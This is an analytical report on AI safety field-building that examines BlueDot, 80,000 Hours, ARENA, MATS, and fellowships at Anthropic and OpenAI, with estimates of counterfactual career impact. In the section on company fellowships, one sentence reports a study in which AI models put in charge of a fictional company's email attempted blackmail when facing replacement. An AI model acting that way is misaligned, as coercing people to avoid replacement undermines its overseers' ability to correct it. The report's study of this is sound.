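In spring 2026, 80,000 Hours put the number of BlueDot alumni in the field at nearly 1,000. That is hard to reconcile with the estimate that the whole field had about 1,100 people in 2025, because nine out of ten of them would have to be BlueDot alumni. The field had about 400 people in 2022, so even if all of the roughly 700 added since then had taken a BlueDot course, almost 300 of the original 400 would also have to be alumni.

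The most likely explanation is that the two counts include different people. The field's total covers only staff at listed organisations, whereas in its 2022 study BlueDot counted anyone who seemed to be working on safety nearly full-time, wherever they worked. If it used the same approach for its later alumni, it would have included independent researchers living on grants, as well as civil servants and company engineers whose employers aren't on the list. It might also have included people on three-month fellowships. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate from Kairos and Constellation, another field-building organisation, that about 2,300 people will train as fellows in 2026. The field also had some months to grow between the two counts.

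The definition of an AI safety job may have changed too. In mid-2025 BlueDot Impact reported that it had trained about 5,000 people in technical AI safety, AI policy and biosecurity, and that around 1,000 of them had "high-impact jobs". The following spring, 80,000 Hours gave almost the same number but described all the jobs as AI safety roles. If both figures come from one count, some of those 1,000 people may work in biosecurity instead.

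BlueDot believes the field is larger. In late 2025 it put the number of people working full-time on AI safety at about 2,000, and in October 2026 it quoted Erwan as saying that two to three thousand people were working full-time on making AI go well. On those totals, its alumni would make up between a third and a half of the field, which is plausible because the course is free and open to people already working in AI safety.

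### What a 10% effect would mean

The estimate of nearly 100 careers depends on the 10% effect that 80,000 Hours assumed, but the calculation also works for other effects. If N alumni work in the field and the courses raised each person's chance of joining by a proportion r, then N ÷ (1 + r) of them would have joined anyway, and the courses account for the remaining N × r ÷ (1 + r). The results below are for 1,000 alumni in the field out of 7,000 people taught.

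| Assumed increase in the chance of joining | Would have joined anyway | Careers due to the courses | People taught per extra career |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 990 | 10 | 700 |
| 10% | 910 | 90 | 77 |
| 30% | 770 | 230 | 30 |

Uncertainty about how many alumni work in AI safety matters less than uncertainty about the effect. If only 500 do, every figure in the third column halves, while moving from a 1% effect to a 30% effect multiplies the result by about 23.

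BlueDot's 2022 study offers a rough check on the 10% that 80,000 Hours assumed. If the course changed the careers of all 20 people, 103 of the 123 would have been in the field anyway, and the course raised the number by 19%. If it changed only 11 careers, the increase was 10%. For 1,000 alumni, the same proportions give roughly 90 to 160 changed careers. The 80,000 Hours assumption is therefore at the low end of BlueDot's estimates for its course, but BlueDot was judging its own work without a comparison group.

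The true effect could be much smaller, because people who choose such a course are likely to enter the field anyway. Those 103 people were either working in AI safety when they applied or said they wanted to. People who volunteer for weeks of reading about AI risk have usually already taken the argument seriously and started looking for work in the field. BlueDot then selects the applicants who seem readiest to act. Even now, one of the three groups it designed AGI Strategy for is people already heading into technical safety or governance jobs.

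If a student joins a university club, takes a BlueDot course and then wins a place at MATS, all three programmes can count her as a success. Adding up their estimates could therefore overstate the number of careers that field-building has influenced.

The effect could also be larger than BlueDot's study suggests. Some of the 85 who arrived planning to work on AI safety might have given up before getting a job in it if they hadn't taken the course. Later participants may also have been less committed at the start. By spring 2026, about 14% of everyone BlueDot had taught was in the field, compared with 36% of the 2022 group. Part of the difference is that about half of the 7,000 had taken a course after 2024, so they had had less time to enter the field. But BlueDot was also recruiting more widely. A lawyer who had never considered working on AI is less likely to enter the field than a student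 who already has a plan, but if she does, the course is more likely to be the reason.

80,000 Hours acknowledges that a full calculation would include alumni who join the field later, those who eventually leave it, and the work of course facilitators, but it thinks 100 careers is a reasonable approximation. It also counts every job an alumnus takes as a gain for the field, although another good applicant might have filled some of those jobs.

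BlueDot asks applicants for its Career Transition Grants what the money would change. They might start sooner, work full-time or attempt something more ambitious, and they don't have to show that they would otherwise stay where they are. Because applicants want the money, their predictions may overstate its effect.

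## 80,000 Hours: a general career adviser turns to AI

BlueDot started with a course about AI and then searched more and more widely for people to take it. 80,000 Hours already had an audience, because it had spent more than a decade giving free career advice to readers who might care about malaria, factory farming or nuclear war. In March 2025 it announced that it would focus on AI.

### A careers service for every cause

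The 80,000 Hours website described the world's problems and jobs that people could take to work on them. The organisation also ran a podcast of long interviews with experts, a job board, and one-to-one calls in which advisers discussed people's plans and introduced them to others in the field. The figures below come from its review of 2023 to mid-2025 (80,000 Hours, 2025).

| | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
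|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and contractors (full-time equivalent) | 14.7 | 24.1 | 36.8 |
| Costs | $3.2 million | $6.7 million | $10.4 million |
| Website visits | 3.5 million | 4.6 million | 6.6 million |
| Podcast listening hours | 129,000 | 275,000 | 375,000 |
| Clicks on vacancies | 147,000 | 432,000 | 962,000 |
| Applications for advice | 909 | 5,663 | 9,444 |
| Advice calls | 284 | 1,423 | 1,317 |

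Applications for advice rose tenfold in four years, while calls rose about fivefold by 2023 and then fell. The advisers had far more applicants than they could talk to, so even before the announcement they had begun to favour people interested in AI.

In a 2024 survey of EA members, 59% said 80,000 Hours had been important in getting them involved, a higher share than for any other influence. Many of them therefore felt they had a stake in what it did next.

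### The decision of March 2025

80,000 Hours argued in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* that companies could plausibly build AGI by 2030. Governments hadn't yet settled the laws and norms for AGI, so people who entered the field soon would have more chance to shape them. 80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but didn't have enough writers and researchers to cover it well alongside everything else.

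One piece of evidence for the date was weak. The version that 80,000 Hours posted on EA's online forum cited a question on the forecasting site Metaculus. A reader pointed out that an AI system could satisfy the question by passing a few tests, including assembling a model car, without being able to do work that takes a person weeks. 80,000 Hours agreed that the question was a mediocre stand-in for AGI and said it had mainly wanted to show how far forecasts had moved.

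The existing articles and recordings stayed online. 80,000 Hours also went ahead with a new edition of its general career guide, which it had already sold to Penguin Random House. The job board would still list vacancies in other fields, but fewer. For the foreseeable future, staff would write no new articles on subjects unrelated to AI and do almost no research into other careers. They would judge a topic by how much covering it helped AI go better, which left room for work on engineered pandemics. Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts the podcast, expected about 80% of episodes over the next two years to concern AI, compared with about 12 out of 38 in 2024.

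80,000 Hours set itself a "reasonably high threshold" for changing course again. It promised to work out which signs would show that the plan was failing, and mentioned news about how AI was likely to develop or how much the organisation was achieving. It didn't name a forecast, date or result that would make it reconsider. In its May 2026 strategy, 80,000 Hours wrote that its work would change if it no longer thought AI was the most pressing global problem (80,000 Hours, 2026). This is sensible, but it doesn't give outsiders a way to check whether the organisation should change course.

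In early 2026, 80,000 Hours replaced "AGI by 2030" in its announcement with "AGI within the next decade", explaining that it now thought AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030. It kept the same strategy. This is defensible, because people would also have to start work now to prepare for a danger in 2033, but it suggests that only a much larger change in the forecast would alter the strategy.

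### Finding candidates for particular jobs

One of the two ways 80,000 Hours now recruits for AI work is headhunting. It tried this from 2018 to January 2021, then paused because early data suggested that advice calls achieved more for the money. It restarted the service in 2023, calling it "sourcing" for a while. By 2023 it knew many more people, and there were more jobs to fill. Staff who expected powerful AI soon also preferred a programme that could put someone in a job within months.

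In April 2025, 80,000 Hours introduced a headhunting system that uses a language model to search its records. A hiring manager fills in a form describing the person she needs, the model draws up a list of candidates, and a member of staff checks it. The human work on a search, which had taken between two and five hours, fell to as little as five minutes. The headhunters did not persuade candidates to apply or assess them for the employer.

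From 2023 until the review was published in September 2025, the team carried out 491 searches and learned of 24 placements in which the search had made some difference, about one for every twenty searches. More than half of the searches took place in 2025, so some hires probably hadn't happened yet or the team hadn't heard about them. For 15 of the placements, 80,000 Hours says the job would otherwise probably have stayed empty. Its evidence is that the employer wasn't already considering the candidate and the candidate hadn't applied by another route. This shows that the search found someone new, but without the search the employer might have hired another applicant.

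The team soon had doubts about speed. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* on late 2025 reports that the team moved effort back to searches that people led with AI's help, because a few excellent lists for the best organisations seemed worth more than many good ones.

By summer 2026 demand had grown. In an advert for jobs on the team, Lucia De Santis reported that it had run 187 searches for 79 organisations in one quarter and placed more than 40 people since 2025. The database held over 16,000 candidates, but about half the people employers eventually hired for the roles it searched for had never been in it. The team could not have suggested them, so it wanted to hire someone to find new candidates, partly through fellowships.

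### Video, podcast and advertisements

80,000 Hours also recruits through mass media. In July 2025 it launched a YouTube channel, AI in Context, presented by Aric Floyd. The channel's first long video was a 34-minute account of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI development ends badly. It had nearly two million views within a week and 5.1 million by the time of the review. A second video, about the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", passed three million views. The podcast also turned to video, and YouTube's share of the time people spent on it rose from 20% in 2024 to 64% in June 2025. 80,000 Hours suspected that these viewers were less engaged than its earlier audience.

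80,000 Hours had already learned from paid advertising that a large audience may contain few of the people a recruiter wants. Over two and a half years, it spent $4.8 million on social media advertisements and sponsoring YouTube presenters. Newsletter subscriptions doubled between 2022 and 2024, to 563,000. But when staff studied the results in 2025, they found that the advertisements weren't attracting especially promising people cheaply enough, and they cut the marketing budget from about $3 million a year to $1 million.

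80,000 Hours had not yet put its video programme to the same test, because it had not decided how to measure it. Views and hours are a poor guide to its effect. A reader of 80,000 Hours' forum summary divided the organisation's total costs by the hours people spent on its content, and got $14.90 an hour for 2022 and $18.00 for 2024. The calculation is crude, because the costs include advisers and the job board but the hours do not. Video has since more than doubled the hours, so the cost per hour for 2025 would probably be much lower even if no viewer had changed career.

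In its 2026 strategy, 80,000 Hours describes its intended audience as English-speaking students and professionals, typically aged 18 to 45, who are unusually able and open to thinking impartially about how to do good. It reasons that younger people change careers more readily, while older people can often contribute sooner. Like other recruiters in the field, it believes that a few people account for much of the impact. A video with five million views reaches some of these people and a great many others. Each extra viewer adds almost no cost, but the others become a problem when they apply for jobs. When 80,000 Hours surveyed 91 organisations that use its job board, they reported about 181 new placements, but also more weak applicants than in 2024.

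80,000 Hours says on the front page of its newsletter that it has supported more than 1,000 people in moving their careers towards AI risk. It doesn't explain there what counts as support, and many of these people have probably also taken a BlueDot course.

### The dispute with other EA members

Some EA members complained that 80,000 Hours had decided without consulting the people who relied on it, so student groups and other careers services had no time to prepare. Chana Messinger, who ran the video programme, replied that the organisation had been discussing the idea for more than a year. Another staff member said it had published the strategy so that others could judge it and adjust their plans, though this helped them only after the decision had been made.

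One commenter, who accepted the decision but would have liked more warning, argued that an organisation owes the community more when nobody else can sensibly do its job. He thought this applied to the forum and university groups, but not to career advice, which anyone can offer. Another commenter, Rocky, thought 80,000 Hours would be harder to replace, because it had worked on its advice for thirteen years, appeared prominently in search results and had a name people trusted. Rocky wanted it to keep a small general service under that name and launch the AI work under another.

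80,000 Hours replied that it had considered a separate AI website and might still build one. But it would have needed to find an audience for the new site, and its staff would still have been understating on the old one how urgent they thought AI was. Arden Koehler, who works on the website, also thought that an organisation committed to helping people do the most good had to tell them which problem it believed mattered most.

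The change created a practical problem for student groups, which lost a neutral place to send newcomers. An organiser at the University of Chicago had been asking everyone who finished the introductory course to apply to 80,000 Hours for advice, and now expected to stop. He had already felt uneasy about presenting it as a general service when it leaned so far towards AI. Another commenter said that sending people there now would feel like "a bit of a bait and switch". A third commenter preferred the new arrangement, saying that an adviser with strong views should admit them.

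At 80,000 Hours, Messinger called the loss of newcomers to EA "definitely a hit", though worth it overall, and a colleague hoped that the urgency of AI would attract older people whom the previous message had missed. Niel Bowerman, the chief executive, apologised for the hurt caused by the announcement and said the organisation's purpose was to help solve pressing problems, not to bring people into EA. Nick Laing, the reader he was answering, pointed out that it brought them in anyway. The Centre for Effective Altruism said it would keep promoting EA's principles rather than a single cause and would try to fill some of the gaps.

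A reader who worked on AI full-time doubted that the ranking was certain enough to justify the change. He argued that prioritizing extinction seems to require giving great weight to future generations, and perhaps also betting on tiny chances of enormous gains. Others replied, as Jeyapragasan had, that people can fear AI without sharing EA's concern for future generations. That is true, but it doesn't prove that one more worker achieves more on AI than on factory farming. 80,000 Hours answered that the risk was large enough to be the top priority without such bets, though this might require some concern for people not yet born.

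A broader criticism was that 80,000 Hours had declared the comparison of causes finished, when that comparison had been the core of its work. 80,000 Hours denied this, saying that its career guide would still teach readers to compare problems for themselves and that it still didn't think everyone trying to do the most good should work on AI. In 2026 it continued to call itself "cause-neutral". But comparing problems takes research, and 80,000 Hours now does almost none on careers outside AI. It would probably notice if AI became less dangerous, but it is much less likely to notice another problem becoming more pressing.

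### MacAskill's proposal

William MacAskill, the philosopher who co-founded 80,000 Hours, proposed a different way of combining EA with AI in October 2025. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, he argued that EA should take on the whole task of making the transition to a society with AGI go well, while continuing its existing work on health, animals, pandemics and AI safety. He rejected both the view that EA was a legacy movement with little left to do and the view that it should return to its classic causes, such as global health and animal welfare.

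Much of that task lies outside AI safety as most recruiters understand it. MacAskill's list included the welfare of AI systems, the character developers give them, AI's power to persuade people, the concentration of power, and the governance of space. He thought one more person in these areas would generally do more good than one more in technical safety, because so few people worked on them. They also suited people with EA's habits of following an argument and changing their minds quickly.

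MacAskill's proposal partly answers the charge that cause comparison is over, because people who put AI first still have to choose among very different problems. 80,000 Hours had already moved some way in this direction, and its 2026 strategy lists extreme concentration of power alongside misaligned AI and AI-enabled biological risks. His other subjects are harder to recruit for because a headhunter needs an employer with a vacancy, and few organisations are likely to have one in space governance, for example.

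### The appeal of November 2026

By autumn 2026 the newsletter had narrowed its focus to AI more than the podcast had planned to. 80,000 Hours' *Archive* (2026) lists twelve pieces between 24 September and 30 November, all about AI. The last is subtitled "Spend 2027 working on AI safety".

In it, Rodriguez told listeners that AI companies were close to handing AI development over to their own models, and that people might lose control of the results within 12 to 18 months. She admitted there might be more time. When friends had asked her in the past whether to switch to AI safety, she had hedged, because many were already saving children's lives or sparing animals from torture. Now she asked people working on other causes to stop, and asked anyone who thought they could work on AI safety to make a plan that week and apply for several jobs before Christmas.

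Rodriguez relied on Claire Zabel of Coefficient Giving for recommendations about what to do, and disclosed that Coefficient Giving was one of 80,000 Hours' biggest funders. Zabel's priorities were influencing AI companies, influencing policy that can move fast, and safety research that produces useful results quickly. She also argued for hurrying, because if only a year is left and changing career takes three months, nine months of useful work remain, and each month of delay removes more than a tenth of that time.

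The appeal also shows how far the organisation had moved on slowing AI. In 2025 a reader had argued that there was no safe way to build AGI and that 80,000 Hours should campaign to stop it. A staff member replied that a pause might be good if everyone observed it, but that trying to stop the whole world would be a bad strategy. Rodriguez now wanted people inside and outside the companies to push them to slow down.

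Rodriguez appealed to people who already shared her fear of AI, whatever their skills, whereas targeted outreach starts from a particular skill. Unlike in general outreach, she chose the problem for them, but she left them to find out where they might fit. She suggested that they begin by talking to an automated adviser on the website, which matches people's backgrounds to jobs and projects.

Her evidence that the field can use them is thin. She said that most of the work was badly understaffed, that organisations couldn't grow because they couldn't find the right people, and that money was available for good projects. She didn't say how many vacancies there were or estimate how many beginners existing staff could train in a year, which matters if, as she argued, every month counts. Elsewhere the organisation has argued more fully that newcomers needn't be researchers. In 80,000 Hours' *How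 to Pivot to AI Safety Without Restarting Your Career*, a former writer on religion and medieval history explains that AI safety organisations also need people who can run events, handle hiring or explain the subject to the public. Similar advice from Benjamin Todd, another co-founder, summarised by Zershaaneh Qureshi, includes a plan for changing career in months.

80,000 Hours' own records are more mixed. In 2025 its headhunters could produce more candidate lists than they had suitable jobs for. The number of searches has risen since, which suggests that employers do want more people. And if half of those hired weren't among 16,000 known candidates, it makes sense to look beyond that pool. But none of this shows that employers want people who still have to learn the field.

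Rodriguez said that organisations want people who already understand AI safety and can direct their own work, and that applicants may hear nothing back. Her colleagues who advise career changers find that many give up once they see how much work is involved. She described two people who succeeded, each with something specific to offer. Anca Florescu had run operations at a fast-growing education company for about 15 years. Luca, now at 80,000 Hours, had built a website to match people with AI safety jobs, and got his post when someone who had seen the site recommended him.

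## MATS and ARENA: training engineers and new researchers

A software engineer who takes a BlueDot course will know the arguments, but if she has never looked inside a language model or designed an experiment on one, she won't yet be the independent worker Rodriguez described. ARENA teaches people like her the engineering in about a month. MATS gives people with more preparation about three months of research under an experienced mentor. Some people do both, and MATS recommends ARENA to prospective applicants.

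### A month of machine learning at ARENA

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, follows the format of an earlier machine learning bootcamp at Redwood Research. Its second run lasted six weeks. The program now lasts four or five weeks and takes place at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared office for safety researchers.

ARENA published a report on its seventh run, which took place in January and February 2026 with 29 participants. In the first week, 23 of them took an optional refresher on neural networks and PyTorch, a software library for building them. In the second week, participants studied the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and repeated well-known experiments in interpretability. One of these examines how a model completes "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary" and not "John". The third week covered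 reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. Participants built such systems and studied how companies use people's ratings of answers to train chatbots.

The fourth week covered evaluations. Participants decided which dangerous ability or tendency to test for, wrote questions with a language model's help, and built AI agents to test. In the last week they did their own projects, heard career talks and met former participants who now work in AI safety. They programmed in pairs throughout, and ARENA used their daily feedback to match people who worked well together.

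About 370 people applied for 30 places at ARENA. They took a test of short programming puzzles, like the ones software companies use in job interviews, and those who did well had an interview. ARENA chose 34 of them. Nine couldn't come, and four people who had impressed the staff in earlier rounds joined the remaining 25. Seven participants were software engineers, seven were doctoral students or had recently finished, and three already did AI safety research.

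ARENA tests applicants' programming and also judges how likely each one is to go into AI safety. The skills it teaches are just as useful for capabilities work, and a programming test can't show how an engineer will use them. ARENA advertises mainly where readers already know about AI safety, such as the 80,000 Hours job board.

By the end, participants' average rating of their own skill rose from 3.7 to 7.0 out of 10 in interpretability, from 4.0 to 7.0 in reinforcement learning and from 4.5 to 7.9 in evaluations. They thought they would have needed about nine weeks to learn the material on their own. Four were already in the middle of applying for technical safety jobs, and another 24 were applying or planned to. These figures don't show how many got jobs. ARENA says that earlier participants have gone on to MATS, to the testing organisations Apollo Research and METR, and to the British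 government's AI Security Institute, but it gives no numbers.

The course changed few minds about careers. Participants' confidence that technical AI safety was right for them rose only from 8.3 to 8.7, because ARENA had chosen people who were nearly sure already. It mostly helped them learn faster. Open Philanthropy's grant page, *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator*, records a grant of £817,200. If that covered ARENA's fifth, sixth and seventh runs, which had 84 participants, it came to nearly £10,000 per person, or about £2,000 for each week of study saved. That is expensive if faster learning was the only benefit. The case for ARENA is better if some participants would have given up had they studied alone, or if they found work through people they met at LISA.

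### How MATS chooses its fellows

Each MATS mentor leads or shares a "stream", a research agenda that fellows can join. The mentors for early 2027 include researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Redwood Research. The streams fall into seven tracks, ranging from experiments on AI models to policy and security.

According to MATS, applicants for the winter 2027 cohort first wrote two long answers, named two referees and took a 20-minute reasoning test. Those who wanted to do experimental work then took one or two further assessments, including a coding test of three to five hours. MATS also looked for research taste, a sense of which questions are worth pursuing and how to pursue them. Applicants who passed chose their streams. The mentors then read their applications, often interviewed them or set them more work, and ranked them. MATS made the final matches using rankings from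 both mentors and applicants.

Mentors used to select more of the applicants themselves. In *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, a 2024 applicant describes choosing from 40 mentors. Twelve mentors invited the applicant to an interview and five offered a place, an unusually large number, but the applicant took another opportunity. This system becomes hard to manage as applications increase.

| Cohort | Completed applications |
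|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 1,184 |
| Winter 2024–25 | 878 |
| Summer 2025 | 1,454 |
| Winter 2025–26 | 1,296 |
| Summer 2026 | 2,210 |

These counts come from MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, part of an unsigned analysis of its admissions data on a separate website. The commentary there can be misleading. For example, it describes a modest fall in the share of applicants with doctorates, but the table beside it shows a drop from 28% to 8% in a single round. The counts seem more reliable, since the analysis gives an acceptance rate of 5.7% for summer 2026, which is consistent with the rate of about 4 to 7% on MATS's own website.

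Another part of the analysis, MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, follows the summer 2026 round after removing duplicates. A language model screened 2,203 applications and 1,991 passed. It then scored applicants against written criteria, which left 804 for the mentors. The mentors interviewed or tested 519 people and ranked 189, of whom 126 received offers and 63 went on a waiting list. For experimental work, the formula was:

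score = 0.50 × research skill + 0.35 × technical skill + 0.15 × soft skills

Half of the technical mark was for machine learning engineering, 30% for software engineering and 20% for mathematics. The research mark counted in full only if an applicant's experience was directly relevant to the streams she chose. It was reduced to 85% of its value if she came from a neighbouring area and to 60% if she came from a distant one. This is reasonable when a project lasts three months, but it gives a good biologist a much lower research mark than an equally good AI researcher.

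In its overview of the same analysis, MATS (2026) reports that across three cohorts, applicants with higher scores on CodeSignal, a commercial coding test, were considerably more likely to be admitted. Among those admitted, however, the scores had almost no relation to how highly mentors later rated their work, which is a reason to doubt coding tests. Part of the explanation may be that nearly everyone admitted could program well, so the remaining differences didn't matter much. The result doesn't show that MATS could admit people who can't program.

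Applications as a whole were also weak predictors of mentors' ratings, accounting for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in three successive cohorts. MATS probably turned away some people who would have done as well as those it accepted.

### Three months with a mentor, and sometimes a year

Fellows spend ten to twelve weeks on a project, mostly in Berkeley or London. Those who start in January 2027 will receive a $19,200 stipend, $24,000 for computing, and free housing and food. A research manager on the MATS staff helps each fellow plan the work and introduces them to other people in the field.

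MATS teaches little besides this. It once required fellows to attend seminars and a reading course, and those fellows valued them less than later fellows who could choose whether to attend. In its 2024 report on the field's needs, MATS explained that useful research skills usually take years to develop, so it does better to pick applicants who are "90 percent of the way there" than to train a fast learner from scratch.

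Fellows who show promise can apply for an extension, which provides six months of funding and the chance of six more. MATS has recently accepted about 80% of these applications. In the spring of 2024, when the extension lasted four months, 36 people took part. MATS found that 75% of them published something, counting forum posts and code as well as papers.

As MATS has grown, it has needed more mentors. It had 63 fellows and 20 mentors in the winter of 2023–24, and roughly 120 fellows and 100 mentors by the summer of 2026. That autumn, it held a third cohort in a single year for the first time.

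### What became of MATS alumni

In 2025 MATS reported that 80% of people who had finished the programme before that year were working on AI safety or security, and that 10% had co-founded an organisation in the field. It now puts the share doing this work at 75% for everyone who finished before 2026. This group includes recent graduates who had less time to find work, but some earlier graduates may also have left the field.

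An older survey shows more clearly what such figures can include. In 2024 MATS received answers from 72 former fellows, 46% of those who had taken part in its first four programmes. Of these, 78% worked on alignment: 49% in a job or internship and 29% as independent researchers. One respondent had been applying for AI safety posts for years and found living on short grants too stressful. The true share working on alignment could be anywhere from about 36%, if none of the people who didn't reply did so, to about 90%, if all of them did. MATS said it was also looking up where each former fellow worked, so its later figures may be more reliable.

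*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) gives reasons not to expect the same results from other fellowships. MATS is prestigious, so its fellows may find jobs more easily. Other programmes may lose more people if they are short or remote, or if they admit applicants with little commitment to AI safety.

To estimate its counterfactual impact, MATS asked the 72 respondents whether their publication would have appeared without the program, how much sooner it appeared because of MATS and whether it was better. Of the answers, 78% were that the publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened. This combined figure is hard to use because someone who says "possibly" may mean a one-in-ten chance. MATS also asked whether it had helped people through job applications, and 8% said it had made no difference. One person wrote that Apollo Research would not exist without MATS, which, if true,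 could outweigh most of the other answers.

MATS has also asked fellows what they would have done otherwise. In summer 2023, half said they might have done independent research, 46% might have studied on their own and 41% might have worked at a technology company (they could choose more than one answer). Many were evidently already on their way into the field. In the 2024 survey, 30% of former fellows said they would have come without a stipend.

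There were some drawbacks. One former machine learning engineer thought they would have become a better engineer by staying in their old job. Another respondent left feeling out of place among AI safety researchers. One of the 72 was working on capabilities, as were two others who answered too late for MATS to include them in its statistics.

The summer 2026 round makes a better comparison possible. Mentors thought well enough of the 63 people on the waiting list to rank them, so those who never got a place were close to those who did. MATS could find out in two years what both groups are doing.

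### Iterators, Connectors and Amplifiers

MATS also has to decide which kinds of researcher to train. In the winter and spring of 2024, it interviewed 31 people, including senior researchers, heads of organisations and funders, and sorted researchers into three types. Iterators run experiments in quick succession, learning from each one, usually on an agenda someone else has set. Connectors create new agendas by linking theory to what experiments can test. Amplifiers know enough to follow the research but are most useful as managers and communicators who help others get more done.

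| Where people would work | Most wanted in 2024 | Next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at large AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine learning engineers |
| Organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

The companies had long lists of experiments and too few people to carry them out. Small organisations were usually built around the ideas of their founder, a Connector, and didn't want a second one. They began to need managers as they approached 20 people. Yet many MATS applicants wanted to be Connectors. MATS decided to favour Iterators, who were easier to recognise, train and place, and to avoid turning Amplifiers away by accident.

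A commenter from Anthropic's interpretability team objected that the team's most important vacancy was for a manager and that it relied heavily on research engineers. A MATS researcher replied that one manager makes room for five to ten Iterators, so a training programme still needs to produce more Iterators than managers. That is a reasonable answer about the proportions, but it also means that a missing manager can leave several Iterators without jobs.

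Another reader compared asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need with asking a company how many chief executives it wants. This was a more serious problem for the report, because if the field lacks good new agendas, organisations that already have one will rarely plan to hire the people who could start others. MATS replied that it had deliberately said little about what new organisations would need.

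### What employers wanted by late 2025

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Demand for Iterators was still strong, but most of the technical organisations he spoke to now expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the routine experiments. When a reader asked how well the 2024 report had held up, he said he hadn't formally checked, but the three types still seemed useful to him. AI companies now seemed to want Iterators with exceptional research taste, or something between an Iterator and a Connector.

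This is awkward for MATS, which had turned towards Iterators eighteen months earlier. The 2024 interviewees had not agreed about future needs either, so the new forecast could also turn out wrong. MATS can hedge by choosing people who run experiments well and show some judgment about which ones to run.

Organisations mainly lacked senior people who could supervise others. Each can supervise only a few juniors well, even when there is money to hire more. Organisations therefore looked for people who needed almost no supervision, which made it harder for anyone to become senior. Some larger organisations had supervisors to spare but couldn't get permission to add posts.

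Hiring mistakes take up supervisors' time, so employers relied on the judgement of people they trusted. Teichman found that having worked with a candidate, or hearing a strong recommendation from a known researcher, counted for more than qualifications, interviews or publications. This puts able engineers at a disadvantage if they live in a city with no AI safety researchers, because they have nobody to vouch for them. It also helps explain why people value fellowships for more than training. In a 2025 survey, the MATS alumni who chose to answer most often said the programme had improved their skills (32 people), but nearly as many cited a stronger résumé (30), and others cited connections (24) or a mentor's reference (21).

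AI tools strengthened employers' preference for experience. Some teams at AI companies were moving towards agents that write whole features. Senior engineers could spot and fix bad designs in the agents' code, while juniors tended to accept them and build on them until someone had to rewrite the code. Employers expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years.

Fellows also had almost no chance of getting engineering jobs building safety measures into AI companies' products. This work includes, for example, reducing harmful answers without making a model less accurate or worse at programming. Outsiders can't practise it, and the companies mostly gave it to engineers they already employed.

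Teichman's interviewees suggested several remedies but disagreed about how long to observe candidates. Some employers wanted more than three months, which may not be enough to distinguish an independent researcher from someone who does well under close supervision. Others wanted trials of only four weeks, which would produce less research but let them see four or five times as many people. Interviewees also proposed that mentors fill in a standard assessment of each fellow, covering qualities such as research taste, speed and independence, so that employers who had never met the mentor could better interpret the praise.

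The other proposals concerned training. Engineers would practise on large shared codebases like those at AI companies. People going into governance would work in congressional offices, government agencies or think tanks to learn how officials make policy. Researchers would learn more about forecasting, the economics of computing and the assumptions behind different approaches to safety.

Most of these changes would help employers find people who are nearly ready, but would free little of senior researchers' time. MATS depends on that time, and since 2024 it has added mentors faster than fellows. Research managers could take over some of the work. They are hard to find, but as *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out, a good one needn't be a great researcher. Ryan Kidd of MATS told the podcast Into AI Safety that recruiting Amplifiers was the "low hanging fruit" of field-building. MATS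 acted on this in autumn 2026 by opening a track for founders and field-builders.

### The companies start their own fellowships

AI companies have supervisors, computers and large programs to practise on, and some now offer fellowships. After about a dozen joint projects with outside researchers, Anthropic announced a pilot fellowship for 10 to 15 people, starting in March 2025. It was mainly for mid-career technical people who wanted to move into safety research. Fellows would work full-time with Anthropic's staff for six months without becoming employees, and each would try to produce a paper as first or joint first author.

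More than 200 people have since taken part, and Anthropic has shortened the fellowship to four months. As at MATS, mentors propose projects and fellows choose among them. Each fellow has about $15,000 a month for computing. In one project, fellows put 16 AI models in charge of email at an imaginary company, and models from several developers attempted blackmail when they faced replacement.

Over 65% of fellows have published work from the programme, and over 35% of fellows in past cohorts went on to work full-time on safety at Anthropic. The fellowship gives the company the long trial that Teichman's interviewees had asked for. It may also bring in people who would otherwise have worked for a university or a nonprofit, but Anthropic doesn't estimate how many.

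By September 2026 the Anthropic Fellows Program covered more than safety research. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), a notice for engineering students, lists five tracks for January 2027, which include reinforcement learning, the performance of machine learning systems, and economics and policy as well as safety and security. Reinforcement learning and faster systems can both contribute to capabilities work, so a count of all Anthropic fellows would overstate the number training in AI safety.

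OpenAI (2026) announced its own pilot fellowship on 6 April, for outside researchers, engineers and practitioners. It runs from September 2026 to February 2027 and covers subjects such as supervising AI agents, privacy and serious misuse. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* gives the closing date as 3 May, with decisions due by 25 July. Fellows receive a stipend, technical support and access to OpenAI's models, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026).

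OpenAI announced its safety fellowship within hours of a New Yorker investigation. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026), the New Yorker reported that OpenAI had dissolved two of its safety teams and no longer listed safety among its most significant activities in its tax filings. The fellowship must have taken some planning, so the timing doesn't show why OpenAI started it. But a few months of outside research can't replace a permanent team that sees models before release, and fellows who want to stay in the field will need an employer when their funding ends in February.

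## Established scientists: machine learning researchers and mathematicians

MATS depends on mentors with research careers, and the field has too few of them. One way to get more is to recruit established scientists, either from machine learning or from subjects whose methods might carry over. The approach that works on students is poorly suited to these scientists. A professor who has trained neural networks for fifteen years will notice when an argument relies on a crude picture of training, and she won't defer to a much younger discussion leader. She also has more to lose, because her grants and her students' job prospects depend on colleagues who may regard an AI catastrophe as science fiction. But if she changes direction, some of her students and collaborators may follow, and they will hear about the problem from someone they trust.

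Recruiters can't talk to every established scientist. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, drew more than 10,000 people in 2019. Several prominent researchers have discussed AI risk at length and remain unconvinced. It helped recruiters to know what such researchers objected to before trying to recruit them.

### Interviews with 97 AI researchers

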